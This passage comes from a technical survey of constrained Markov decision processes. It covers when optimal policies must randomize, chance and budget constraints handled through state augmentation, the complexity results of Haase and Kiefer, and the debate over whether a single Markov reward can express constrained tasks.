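The bound of n + 1 policies applies to rewards that add up over states and actions. Main and Randour ask how far it extends to other measures of a run, such as whether the run ever reaches a goal or whether its total time stays below a limit. Their example is a commuter who can cycle or take a train, which a strike will probably delay. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with a probability above 90 percent and keep the average journey below 27. No deterministic strategy achieves both, even with memory, but the commuter can do so by choosing at random, before setting out, between always trying the train and trying it twice before cycling.

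The general result covers any d measures whose expected values are finite under every strategy. Every strategy has exactly the same expected values as some mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic strategies, which may use memory. One objective and n constraints make n + 1 measures, but an optimal mixture still needs at most n + 1 deterministic strategies, as before, rather than n + 2. This is because an optimal point lies on the boundary of the achievable set, where one fewer strategy is enough.

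Main and Randour also show that, under the same condition, the agent doesn't need to randomize if its goals have a strict order of priority, meaning that it compares strategies on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. Every randomized strategy then has a deterministic alternative that is at least as good. Randomizing helps when the agent has to balance the measures against each other.

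The condition that expected values be finite is necessary. Suppose the dock robot earns 1 for each step it waits, without discounting, but must eventually leave with probability 1. Any fixed departure time gives a finite total, and never leaving violates the requirement. But the robot can draw its departure time at random, leaving after 1 step with probability 1/2, after 2 steps with probability 1/4, after 4 steps with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible time adds 1/2 to the expected total, so the total is infinite even though the robot leaves with probability 1. No mixture of finitely many departure times can match this, because its expected total is always finite. Main and Randour prove that finite mixtures can still approximate the expected values to any precision in such cases, provided the values are well defined.

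Some problems need no mixing. Feinberg and Piunovskiy, in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study models in which no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. With discounting and bounded rewards, every policy in such a model has the same expected totals as some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. The example in which the parcel's weight decided the route is a special case of this result.

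### Long-run averages

Without discounting, a per-state randomized policy cannot always match a mixture, even in expectation. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) constructs MDPs with undiscounted total rewards in which a policy that changes over time has an occupancy measure that no per-state policy can match.

The dock robot shows how this happens with long-run averages. Suppose it earns 1 for every step at the dock and must be away at least half of the time on average. If it draws once between "always wait" and "leave at once" with equal odds, it meets the requirement and earns an average of 1/2 per step. A per-state policy cannot do this. If the robot waits with probability 1, it never leaves and breaks the requirement. If it leaves with any positive probability at each step, however small, it eventually leaves for good, and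 its long-run average reward is 0.

To match the fair draw under discounting, the robot should leave with probability 1/11 per step when γ is 0.9, and 1/101 when γ is 0.99. This probability tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, but a robot that leaves with probability 0 never leaves. The policy also becomes sensitive to small errors well before γ reaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a robot that leaves with probability 0.02 instead of 1/101 waits for only 33 percent of its discounted time, not 50 percent. An error of one percentage point in the single draw would change that share by only one point.

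The difficulty arises because under "always wait" the robot stays either at the dock or away forever, depending on where it starts. Each is a recurrent class, a set of states that a run keeps visiting forever once it has entered. Derman and Strauch report that per-state randomized policies can achieve all possible long-run frequencies if every deterministic per-state policy has at most one recurrent class. Otherwise, there may be frequencies that other policies can achieve and per-state randomized policies can't. A policy that also uses the time doesn't have this limitation. The robot can leave with probability 1/2 at the first step and never afterwards, just as in the discounted case. Mixtures also work. According to Strauch and Veinott, Derman proved in 1964 that one draw among deterministic per-state policies is always enough for long-run frequencies.

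The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the robot could return to the dock, a policy of staying wherever it is would still have two recurrent classes. But the robot could then leave the dock with probability 0.1 per step and return with probability 0.1 per step. In the long run it would spend half its time in each place and earn the same average of 1/2, without drawing a policy before the run.

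## Reaching a goal with a given probability and staying within a budget with a given probability

At the two crossings, the robot's expected cost did not determine how often a run ended with a cost of 2. An operator who limits that frequency is setting a chance constraint. The linear program can handle such a constraint only if the state records enough of the past to tell whether the run has succeeded. For goals and forbidden areas, a marker with two or three values is enough. For a budget, the state must include the total spent so far, which can make the problem much larger.

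### Constraints on the whole run and constraints at each step

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Let G be a set of goal states and F a set of forbidden states, with no state in both. A reach-avoid constraint with threshold p is

P(for some step k, s_k is in G and none of s₀, …, s_{k−1} is in F) ≥ p.

If F is empty, the agent only has to reach the goal. If there is no goal and the agent has to stay out of F throughout, control engineers speak of invariance. A budget constraint concerns a total instead of places. If step t costs c_t ≥ 0 and the budget is B, it is

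P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1} ≤ B) ≥ p.

Both are joint constraints, meaning that one probability covers the whole run. A stage-wise constraint limits the risk at each step separately, for example by requiring P(s_k is in F) ≤ 0.05 for every step k, where F is the set of failure states. If the risk is 5 percent at each of 20 steps, the share of runs that fail is 5 percent when the same runs are in F at every step, about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) when the steps are independent, and 100 percent when each run is in F exactly once, with a different twentieth of the runs in F at each step. Schmid and colleagues consider a guarantee on the whole run more meaningful for tasks with an end, but note that engineers often use stage-wise limits for systems that run indefinitely, because the probability of staying safe forever is usually zero.

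Budget constraints can also apply at every step. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, calls a constraint "anytime" if it must hold for the running total throughout the run, not just at the end. When costs are never negative, the two requirements are equivalent, because a run that exceeds its budget can't get back under it. The difference matters for a robot that can recharge, since it might run out of power at noon and still end the day with a full battery.

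### A marker for success

A robot that is in the goal at step 30 has succeeded only if it avoided the forbidden area on the way, and its position doesn't show whether it did. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, therefore add a marker b to the state. The marker is 1 until the robot enters either the goal or the forbidden area. It changes to 2 if the robot enters the goal first and to 0 if it enters the forbidden area first, and then stays fixed. Its next value depends only on its current value and the next state, so the pair (s, b) is again the state of an MDP. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end when b = 2 and nothing otherwise, the expected total reward equals the reach-avoid probability, so the constraint on that probability is one more linear inequality in the occupancy measure. The marker at most triples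 the number of states. For invariance, or for reaching a goal with no forbidden area, it needs only two values.

Suppose a robot drives two legs. On the first it strays into a forbidden area with probability 0.1, whatever it does. On the second it can drive normally, which costs nothing and adds a 0.2 chance of straying, or carefully, which costs 5 and adds none. It must stay out of the area for the whole run with probability at least 0.81. With the marker, the best policy drives carefully half of the time if the run is still safe, and never otherwise. It succeeds with probability 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.81, at an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25. A robot without the marker has to drive carefully in half of all runs, including those it has already lost, and pays 2.50. (A later section asks whether anyone wants a robot that stops taking care once it has failed.)

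This construction would not work if the success reward were discounted. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for arriving at step 50 counts as 0.61, so the discounted total is lower than the probability of arrival and gives early arrivals more weight. When runs have a fixed length, the program has separate frequencies for each step, so the designer can discount the payoff and leave the success reward undiscounted.

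For runs without a fixed end, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, replace discounted frequencies with the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. This number can be infinite if the agent wanders forever, so they delete all states from which no target is reachable and show that the agent loses nothing by keeping some chance of reaching a target from every remaining state. The counts are then finite. If a run stays in a target once it arrives there, and some policy meets a given set of thresholds on reaching targets, then a policy that randomizes based only on the current state can meet them too.

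### The amount already spent

A marker that records only "within budget" or "over budget" is too coarse, because the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with a budget of 5. The first stage costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. For the second stage, the agent chooses between a fixed cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

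| After spending 1 | After spending 3 | Probability of a total of at most 5 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Fixed price | 1/2 | 5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| Fixed price | Gamble | 3/4 | 5.25 |
| Gamble | Fixed price | 1/4 | 5.25 |

An agent that ignores what it has spent stays within budget half of the time, even if it randomizes. An agent that knows the amount can pay the fixed price after spending 1 and gamble after spending 3, when the fixed price would certainly exceed the budget. The table also shows that limiting expected cost can be very different from limiting the probability of overspending. If the expected total may not exceed 5, the only policy allowed is to always pay the fixed price, which overspends in half of all runs. The policy that stays within budget most often has a higher expected cost.

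As with the two crossings, the solution is to add the amount spent to the state. This amount can be 0, 1, …, B, with one extra value for all totals above B. A model with 1,000 states and a budget of 10,000 units then grows to about ten million states, before counting time steps.

Solving the larger problem takes time polynomial in B. But a budget of a million takes only about 20 binary digits to write down, and each further digit doubles the number of amounts to track, so the time is exponential in the length of the problem's description. Haase and Kiefer asked whether a better method could avoid this growth. For models in which a run never returns to a state before the end, they proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps a very long time. PSPACE contains all of NP. For models with loops, the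 problem is EXP-complete if the condition may combine several inequalities, such as a total between 10 and 20, so every method needs exponential time in the worst case. They left open whether the plain condition "at most B" is equally hard in models with loops.

Haase and Kiefer's proof for the case without loops starts from a puzzle in which two players take turns to accept or refuse the numbers in a list. One of them, Odd, wants the accepted numbers to add up to exactly T, and deciding whether Odd can always succeed is PSPACE-complete. In the MDP, the agent takes Odd's role, random choices replace the opponent's, and each accepted number is added to the total cost. An agent that only had to stay within a budget would refuse every number. Haase and Kiefer therefore give each accepted number a tiny chance, proportional to its size, of ending the run at once, which counts as a success if the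 total is still within the budget. A run that reaches the end of the list fails. The agent's chance of success therefore rises with the total, as long as it stays within the budget, so the agent has to aim for exactly B, as Odd aims for T.

Deciding whether a fixed plan stays within budget with a given probability is NP-hard, even with no choices to make. In *Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains*, Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey later placed a version of this problem in the counting hierarchy, a family of counting problems within PSPACE. These worst-case results depend on large numbers. If the budget is a few hundred units, the larger linear program may be quite manageable.

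### Approximate and learned policies for budgets

An operator who accepts a small error can avoid the exponential growth. McMahan notes that finding a feasible policy is NP-hard for every common type of constraint except limits on expected cost, even if the agent may randomize. He then gives what he calls the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints. If the agent may exceed a budget B with probability at most δ, the method finds a policy whose payoff is at least the true optimum and whose spending exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ + ε. For a budget of 100, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, the policy may spend more than 100.01 in up to 11 percent of runs. The guarantee assumes finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints.

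The method treats permitted risk as something the agent allocates. An agent in state s with an allowance b for the probability of failure picks an action a together with an allowance b(s′) for each possible next state, such that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b.

The constraint on the whole run becomes a condition at every step, and the agent may take more risk in some branches if it takes less in others. Finding the best allocation is hard because the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, is a special case. McMahan sets the allowance for one next state at a time and rounds the partial sums to multiples of a small unit. The rounding keeps the number of sums manageable but introduces the error ε.

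Learning algorithms can also take the amount spent as an input. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives the agent a "stock" z that starts at minus the budget and becomes (z + c)/γ after each step, where c is the step's cost and γ is the discount factor. Dividing by γ adjusts the remaining budget for the discounting of later costs. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 10, an agent that spends 1 has 9 left, which covers costs of 10 at the next step because they count for only 0.9 as much. The budget enters only through the starting value of z, so an operator can change the budget without retraining the agent.

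Their main experiments limit the expected amount above the budget rather than the probability of overspending. The theory they build on requires a penalty that grows gradually with the total cost, which rules out one that jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget. In a simulated driving task, they compared an agent limited in this way with a version limited only in expected cost. That version kept its average cost just below the budget but often exceeded the budget, sometimes spending more than twice as much. The agent with a limit on the excess had an expected excess of almost zero and gave up relatively little reward.

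### One probability or several requirements

An agent that only has to maximize one probability never needs to randomize. If the state includes the marker or the amount spent, that probability is the expected total of a single reward, and an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to steer a simulated quadcopter through a labyrinth despite random disturbances that push it off course. The model freezes a run as soon as the quadcopter reaches the target or a wall, and gives a reward of 1 if the run ends in the target. Working backwards from the last step then gives a deterministic rule, and the quadcopter succeeded in 40 percent of runs when it followed this rule.

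A deterministic policy is also enough when there is a single threshold and nothing else to optimize. If any policy stays within budget with probability at least p, so does the deterministic policy that maximizes this probability, which is why Haase and Kiefer consider only deterministic policies.

Randomizing can help when the agent must balance the probability of success against another objective. Suppose the agent in their example must stay within the budget of 5 with probability at least 0.6 and, subject to that, minimize its expected cost. It should pay the fixed price after spending 1. Gambling with probability q after spending 3 gives an overall success probability of 1/2 + q/4 and an expected cost of 5 + q/4. The best choice is q = 0.4, with an expected cost of 5.1, while the only feasible deterministic policy (q = 1) has an expected cost of 5.25. The agent therefore has to randomize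 as well as track how much it has spent.

An agent that must meet two probability thresholds may need to randomize even when it has nothing to maximize. Etessami and colleagues give the example of a server with two clients, each of whom should have a high probability of getting every request answered, where serving one better may mean serving the other worse. Their simplest example has two targets and three actions. The first action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If the agent must reach target 1 with probability at least 0.55 and target 2 with probability at least 0.25, no single action meets both thresholds, but choosing between the first and third actions with a fair coin meets both exactly.

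For more complicated requirements, the agent may need both chance and memory. Another of their examples has the same structure as the dock robot from the previous section. The agent must have some chance of returning to one place forever and some chance of returning to another forever, but it can't go back to the first place after leaving for the second. No per-state policy meets both requirements, but the agent can meet them by flipping a coin once, on its first visit to the first place, and remembering that it has already flipped.

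Checking whether a given set of thresholds is achievable takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Listing every trade-off is harder because, as Etessami and colleagues show, the curve of best achievable pairs of probabilities can have more corners than any polynomial in the number of states, even for two targets. A polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate the curve to within any chosen percentage.

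### Finding the two policies and the odds

Schmid and colleagues (2023) also gave a method for finding the two deterministic policies whose mixture is optimal under an invariance constraint, and the probability of choosing each. The task is to minimize the expected cost C(π) of a policy π subject to V(π) ≥ α, where V(π) is the probability that the policy stays safe throughout the run.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the method minimizes C(π) − λV(π). This is equivalent to giving the agent a bonus of λ at the end of every run in which the marker still reads "safe". The resulting problem is an ordinary MDP, so working backwards from the last step gives a deterministic policy. Once the marker shows that a run has failed, the agent can no longer earn the bonus, so the policy from then on is the same for all λ and needs to be computed only once.

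Raising λ never makes the resulting policy less safe or less costly, so bisection can find the right value. The search starts between 0 and

λ_max = (C_safe − C_cheap) / (V_safe − α),

where C_safe and V_safe belong to the safest policy and C_cheap is the lowest possible cost. The policy for λ_max always meets the requirement. It does at least as well as the safest policy on C − λV, so it can fall short of V_safe by at most (C_safe − C_cheap)/λ_max, which equals V_safe − α. At each step, the method solves the problem for the midpoint of the interval. If the resulting safety is at most α, the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and otherwise the new upper end.

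When the interval is small enough, there is a cheap policy with safety V_low ≤ α at its lower end and a safer one with safety V_high at its upper end. Before each run, the agent draws the safer policy with probability

(α − V_low) / (V_high − V_low)

and the cheaper one otherwise, so its overall safety is exactly α. After M halvings, the expected cost of this mixture is at most λ_max/4 × (1/2)ᴹ above the optimum.

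For the delivery robot, with payoffs as negative costs and α = 0.90, λ_max is 6/0.08 = 75. The midpoint 37.5 selects the slow route, since 4 + 0.98 × 37.5 is slightly more than 10 + 0.80 × 37.5. The next midpoint, 18.75, selects the fast route. The lower end gives a safety of 0.80 and the upper end 0.98 however long the search continues, because no λ selects a deterministic policy with a safety of 0.90. The formula then gives the probability of taking the slow route as (0.90 − 0.80)/(0.98 − 0.80) = 5/9, as before.

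The method works because mixing two policies produces every combination of cost and safety on the straight line between them. The best achievable cost is therefore a convex function of the required safety, and λ is its slope. On a straight segment of the curve, the agent has to mix the policies at the two ends, but where the curve bends smoothly, as it can in continuous problems, a single deterministic policy has exactly the required safety. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Schmid and colleagues replaced the bisection in 2024 with two linear programs. These find the exact λ and then the two policies to mix, which are the lowest-cost and the safest of those optimal for that λ. The method also covers reach-avoid constraints.

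### Simpler substitutes

Many engineers avoid the marker by using the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. It says that the probability of entering the forbidden area at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities of being there at each step:

P(unsafe at some step) ≤ Σ P(unsafe at step k).

The right side is an expected total that needs no additions to the state, since each unsafe step counts as 1. A policy that keeps this total below 1 − α always meets the real constraint. But the total is the expected number of unsafe steps, so a run that spends five steps in the forbidden area counts five times.

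Summing the risk at each step overstates the probability of failure more when unsafe steps cluster in the same runs. With 20 independent steps at a risk of 0.005 each, the sum is 0.10, close to the true probability of 0.095. Schmid and colleagues give a three-step example in which the sum ranks two policies in the wrong order. One policy enters the forbidden area at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays there. The other enters it only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The sums are 0.3 and 0.2, so if the two policies have equal costs, a penalty per unsafe step favors the riskier one, however large the penalty. A limit of 0.25 on the sum would reject the first policy, which fails in 10 percent of runs, and accept the second, which fails in 20 percent.

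They also compared their method with one that limits the summed risk, which Ono and others published in 2015 for planning in space exploration. The test used a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed, chooses its direction at each of 20 steps and drifts at random. Its cost is the squared distance from the centre of a square field. In the second of two experiments, the forbidden area lay in the middle of the field, so the lowest-cost places were also the unsafe ones.

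| Required probability of staying safe | Expected cost, marker method | Expected cost, summed-risk method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4122 | 5822 |
| 0.1 | 1522 | 4113 |

The marker method cuts the cost by 29 percent at a safety of 0.6 and by 63 percent at 0.1. To find the source of the difference, Schmid and colleagues also ran a hybrid that chooses policies by summed risk but measures their safety exactly. Its cost at 0.1 was 3,330, so overestimating the risk of a given policy accounts for 783 of the 2,591 units of difference at that level, and choosing among the wrong policies accounts for the other 1,808.

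Few operators would accept a safety of 0.1, and the gap narrows at stricter requirements. It closes only if a policy with a safety of 1 exists. The comparison uses one layout on a coarse grid. Part of the saving comes from runs that have already failed and then cross the forbidden area at no further penalty, and an operator may not count this as an improvement.

For budgets, the corresponding shortcut is Markov's inequality. If costs are never negative, the probability that the total reaches m is at most the expected total divided by m. An operator can therefore guarantee a limit on the probability of overspending by setting a low enough limit on expected cost, without tracking the amount spent. In Haase and Kiefer's example, costs are whole numbers, so overspending a budget of 5 means spending at least 6. The best policy has an expected total of 5.25, so Markov's inequality only guarantees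 that its risk of overspending is at most 5.25/6, or 0.875, although the true risk is 0.25. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.25 this way, the operator would have to keep the expected total at or below 1.5. No policy can do that because every run costs at least 2, even though the best policy meets the original requirement.

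## The view that no single reward can state such a task

All the methods described so far treat the payoff and the requirement separately. A designer who could replace both with one reward would have an ordinary MDP, which is easier to solve. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one reward, implies that such a reward exists. Critics offer constrained problems as a counterexample, and they have a short proof for tasks whose best policy must randomize.

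Much other work builds on the hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, building agents that learn to maximize reward is enough to build AI. In 2021 Silver and colleagues proposed that maximizing reward is enough to account for intelligence. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post by critics of that proposal, Silver and colleagues meant reward as a single number and cited Sutton. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax.

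### Three senses of "expressing a task"

In the weakest sense, a reward expresses a task if the right policy is among the reward's optimal policies. A reward of 0 for every action meets this condition for any task, because it makes every policy optimal, including the wrong ones.

A more useful requirement is that the optimal policies are exactly those that solve the task. An agent that maximizes the reward perfectly will then do the right thing. When the right policy is deterministic, such a reward is easy to write down: it pays 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Only an agent that follows the policy in every state it reaches can earn the maximum. (The designer has to know the policy already, so this shows only that the reward exists.)

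In the strictest sense, a reward states a task only if, whenever one policy is better than another for the task, it also earns more reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) mainly use this sense in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. They argue that a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that the algorithm may produce. They call the question of whether a reward can pick out one right policy "rather trivial", because the answer is yes for every deterministic policy. The question is not trivial for constrained problems, because their best policy may not be deterministic.

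### The impossibility proof

Take any reward on states and actions, and let π be an optimal policy for it. Suppose that in some state s, which π reaches with positive probability, it sometimes takes action a and sometimes action b. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = Q(s, b).

If a were worth more than b, the agent could earn more total reward than π by taking a on its first visit to s whenever π would take b, then acting optimally. But π is optimal, so a cannot be worth more.

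Every action that π uses is therefore a best action in the state where π uses it. Choosing one of these actions for each state gives a deterministic policy that reaches only states π also reaches and takes only best actions there, so it is optimal too. Any reward with a randomized optimal policy thus also has deterministic optimal policies that use the same actions.

When no deterministic policy solves a constrained problem, a reward may still make one of the problem's solutions optimal. The deterministic policies built from that solution's actions are then optimal too. None of them solves the problem, so each either breaks the constraint or has a lower payoff than the solution. The reward's optimal policies are therefore not exactly the problem's solutions. The reward also ranks policies incorrectly, because it ties the solution with worse policies.

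For the delivery robot, a reward amounts to an average f for the fast route and an average g for the slow one. A robot that takes the slow route with probability q earns f(1 − q) + gq. If f is larger, the only optimal policy is to always go fast, and a fifth of the parcels never arrive. If g is larger, the robot always goes slow and has a payoff of 4 instead of 6.67. If the two are equal, the right policy, q = 5/9, is finally optimal, but so is every other policy. (Adding the constraint to the payoff at the right multiplier produces exactly this tie, as the next section explains.)

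*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example with two constraints, in which an agent must divide its time between the places it monitors. If the designer combines the rewards into a weighted sum, the agent can maximize that sum with policies that break the constraints. The only weights that make a correct policy optimal give the agent the same reward in every state, which makes every other policy optimal too.

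Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, reach a similar conclusion for a larger class of problems, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The class includes constrained MDPs and imitating an expert. They show that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot, in general, express these problems. The title refers to their remedy, a game in which one player chooses the policy and another keeps adjusting the reward, so reward is enough only if it can change while the agent learns.

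The proof also assumes that the reward depends on what the agent does, not on the probability with which it chose to do it. If the robot's action set q itself, a reward of −(q − 5/9)² would have the right mixture as its only optimum. Some learning algorithms similarly add an entropy term that rewards the agent for being unpredictable, which can make a random policy uniquely optimal. Szepesvári accordingly claims only that a constrained MDP cannot in general be turned into an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions.

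### Rewards that depend on the whole run

A Markov reward ignores the past, so it might seem that a reward with memory would do better. Bowling and colleagues describe the most general reward of this kind. Let u be a utility for each possible history, meaning the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. The reward for a step is then the change that the step makes to u:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step).

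Over a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The method can express goals that no Markov reward can. Suppose the robot that comes to the same crossing twice gets a utility of 1 if it crosses directly the first time and takes the detour the second, and 0 otherwise. That sequence is then the only best one.

But a utility on histories cannot single out a random policy either. The expected utility of a policy is

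Σ P(h) u(h),

where the sum runs over all possible complete histories h. By Kuhn's theorem, every random policy is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic history-dependent policies, so its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs. An average can equal the maximum only if every policy with positive weight reaches the maximum. (In a mixture of infinitely many policies, those that fall short must have a total weight of zero.) So whenever a random policy is optimal, some deterministic history-dependent policy is optimal too.

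The delivery robot makes only one decision, so its policy cannot depend on the past. A utility on histories can depend on both the route and whether the parcel arrives, so the designer sets four numbers instead of two. The expected utility is still a straight line in q, so its maximum is at one end or, if the line is flat, everywhere. When there are many decisions, a deterministic policy with memory may be able to meet the constraint by, for instance, following a rota, and a utility on histories could then make that policy the only optimum. A later section discusses such schedules.

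### The independence axiom

Expected-utility theory explains why memory is no help. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between probability distributions over outcomes amount to maximizing the expected value of some utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires a verdict, possibly indifference, on every pair of distributions. Transitivity rules out cycles. The third axiom, independence, says that for any distributions A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

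A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with food. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. The chance of chocolate is the same in both, so it should not affect the comparison.

The delivery requirement violates this axiom. The slow route is better than the fast one, because the fast one is infeasible. Now mix each of them with the slow route, which gets a weight of 60 percent. The first mixture is just the slow route. The second is 40 percent fast and 60 percent slow, so independence says that it must be worse than the slow route alone. Yet it reaches the goal with probability

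0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.908

and has a payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. It meets the requirement and pays 2.4 more than the slow route, so it is better.

The preference reverses because the slow route's success rate is 0.08 above the threshold, and in the mixture this surplus offsets the shortfall from the fast trips. The value of going fast therefore depends on what happens in the other runs. But in an expected utility, each outcome contributes its own utility times its probability, whatever the alternatives are.

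The requirement also violates the fourth axiom, continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be the best policy, which takes the slow route with probability 5/9, B the slow route and C the fast route. Since A meets the threshold exactly, mixing in any amount of C makes it infeasible and therefore worse than B. The only other mixture is A itself, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. According to Bowling and colleagues, Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to allow utilities with several dimensions, but that would not be enough here, because the delivery preferences also violate independence.

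Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both violations in a problem with two steps and four possible histories. The agent maximizes its expected total under r₁ while keeping the total under r₂ at zero or above. History LL earns 1 under r₁ but −1 under r₂, so it is infeasible, and a fair coin flip between RL and RR, which earns 1/2 and 0, is better. When each is mixed equally with RR, which earns 0 and 1, both become feasible. The mixture with LL now earns 1/2 and the other 1/4, so the order reverses. (Their example for continuity contains a slip, since it treats RR as infeasible although RR meets the constraint. Putting LL in its place makes the example work.)

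### What the main papers prove

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove the best-known result in this debate in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learning agent. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each type, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. The result is not about constraints, and all the policies they consider are deterministic and depend only on the current state.

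In their main example, the agent visits two states and has the same two actions in each. Alice accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so the rejected policies are optimal too. The impossibility proof above uses the same reasoning, but no policy here involves chance. The same problem arises in a more familiar task, where the agent must keep moving in one direction on a grid and any direction will do.

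Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. They ran it on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They mention constrained MDPs only as a direction for further research. They also set aside rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

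Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks whether constraints could express the same tasks. Acceptable policies no longer have to be optimal; they only have to reach a reward threshold that unacceptable ones miss. A single reward can separate the two groups this way if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Several rewards, each with its own threshold, can do so if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. Deterministic policies are corners of the polytope of occupancy measures, so the second condition holds for any set of them, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one.

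In the two-state task, Miura uses two rewards with γ = 0.9. The second action earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and the thresholds are 2 and −8, so a policy's discounted count of second actions must be between 2 and 8. Always taking the first action gives 0 and always taking the second gives 10, while both acceptable policies fall within the range. Constraints can thus separate policies that one reward cannot. But if the agent may randomize, these constraints also admit a fair coin flip between the two rejected policies, which has an expected count of 5. The constraints therefore don't ensure that the agent varies its actions within each run.

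Skalse and Abate address constraints directly and compare all per-state randomized policies. Their general theorem covers tasks that rank policies only by the expected totals of several rewards. If a single reward produces that ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. This is because the value of a single reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so if it is also the same for any two policies with equal totals, it must be a linear function of those totals. Skalse and Abate compare this with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are.

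They then apply the theorem to a constraint. Their ranking puts every feasible policy above every infeasible one, orders the feasible policies by payoff, and orders the infeasible ones by how close they come to the threshold. No single reward produces this ranking except in degenerate cases, where every policy meets the constraint, no policy exceeds the threshold, or the two rewards rank all policies alike. In the delivery robot example, the policy improves as q rises from 0 to 5/9 and then gets worse. No weighted sum can match this, because its value is a straight line in q and so cannot rise and then fall.

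Skalse and Abate suggest, as an intuition for their results, that the best policy may have to depend on the past. That cannot be the reason when policies are ranked only by expected totals with a common discount factor, because every policy with memory has the same totals as some policy that randomizes based only on the current state. In this case, a single reward fails to capture the need to randomize. Their earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, draws the boldest conclusion from this line of argument.

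Bowling and colleagues consider the widest range of policies, including those that use both history and chance, and compare policies by the distributions over histories they produce. They add a fifth axiom to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern and prove that preferences satisfy all five exactly when a Markov reward represents them, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. Under the fifth axiom, roughly, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor.

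The two-state task of Abel and colleagues violates this fifth axiom. Which action is better in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first state, and a discount factor can weaken a preference but not reverse it. Adding a record of the earlier action to the state solves this problem. No such record can solve the problem with the delivery requirement, which violates independence even when the outcomes are complete histories.

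| Source | Policies compared | What the reward must do | Result for constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | Deterministic, based on the current state | Make exactly the acceptable policies optimal, or match a ranking | Left for further research |
| Miura | Finite sets of per-state policies, with or without chance | Separate acceptable from unacceptable policies by a threshold | Several constraints can express more than one reward |
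| Skalse and Abate | All per-state randomized policies | Match the whole ranking | No single reward, except in degenerate cases |
| Bowling and colleagues | All policies, including those with memory and chance | Match preferences between distributions over histories | Constraints can violate independence and continuity |

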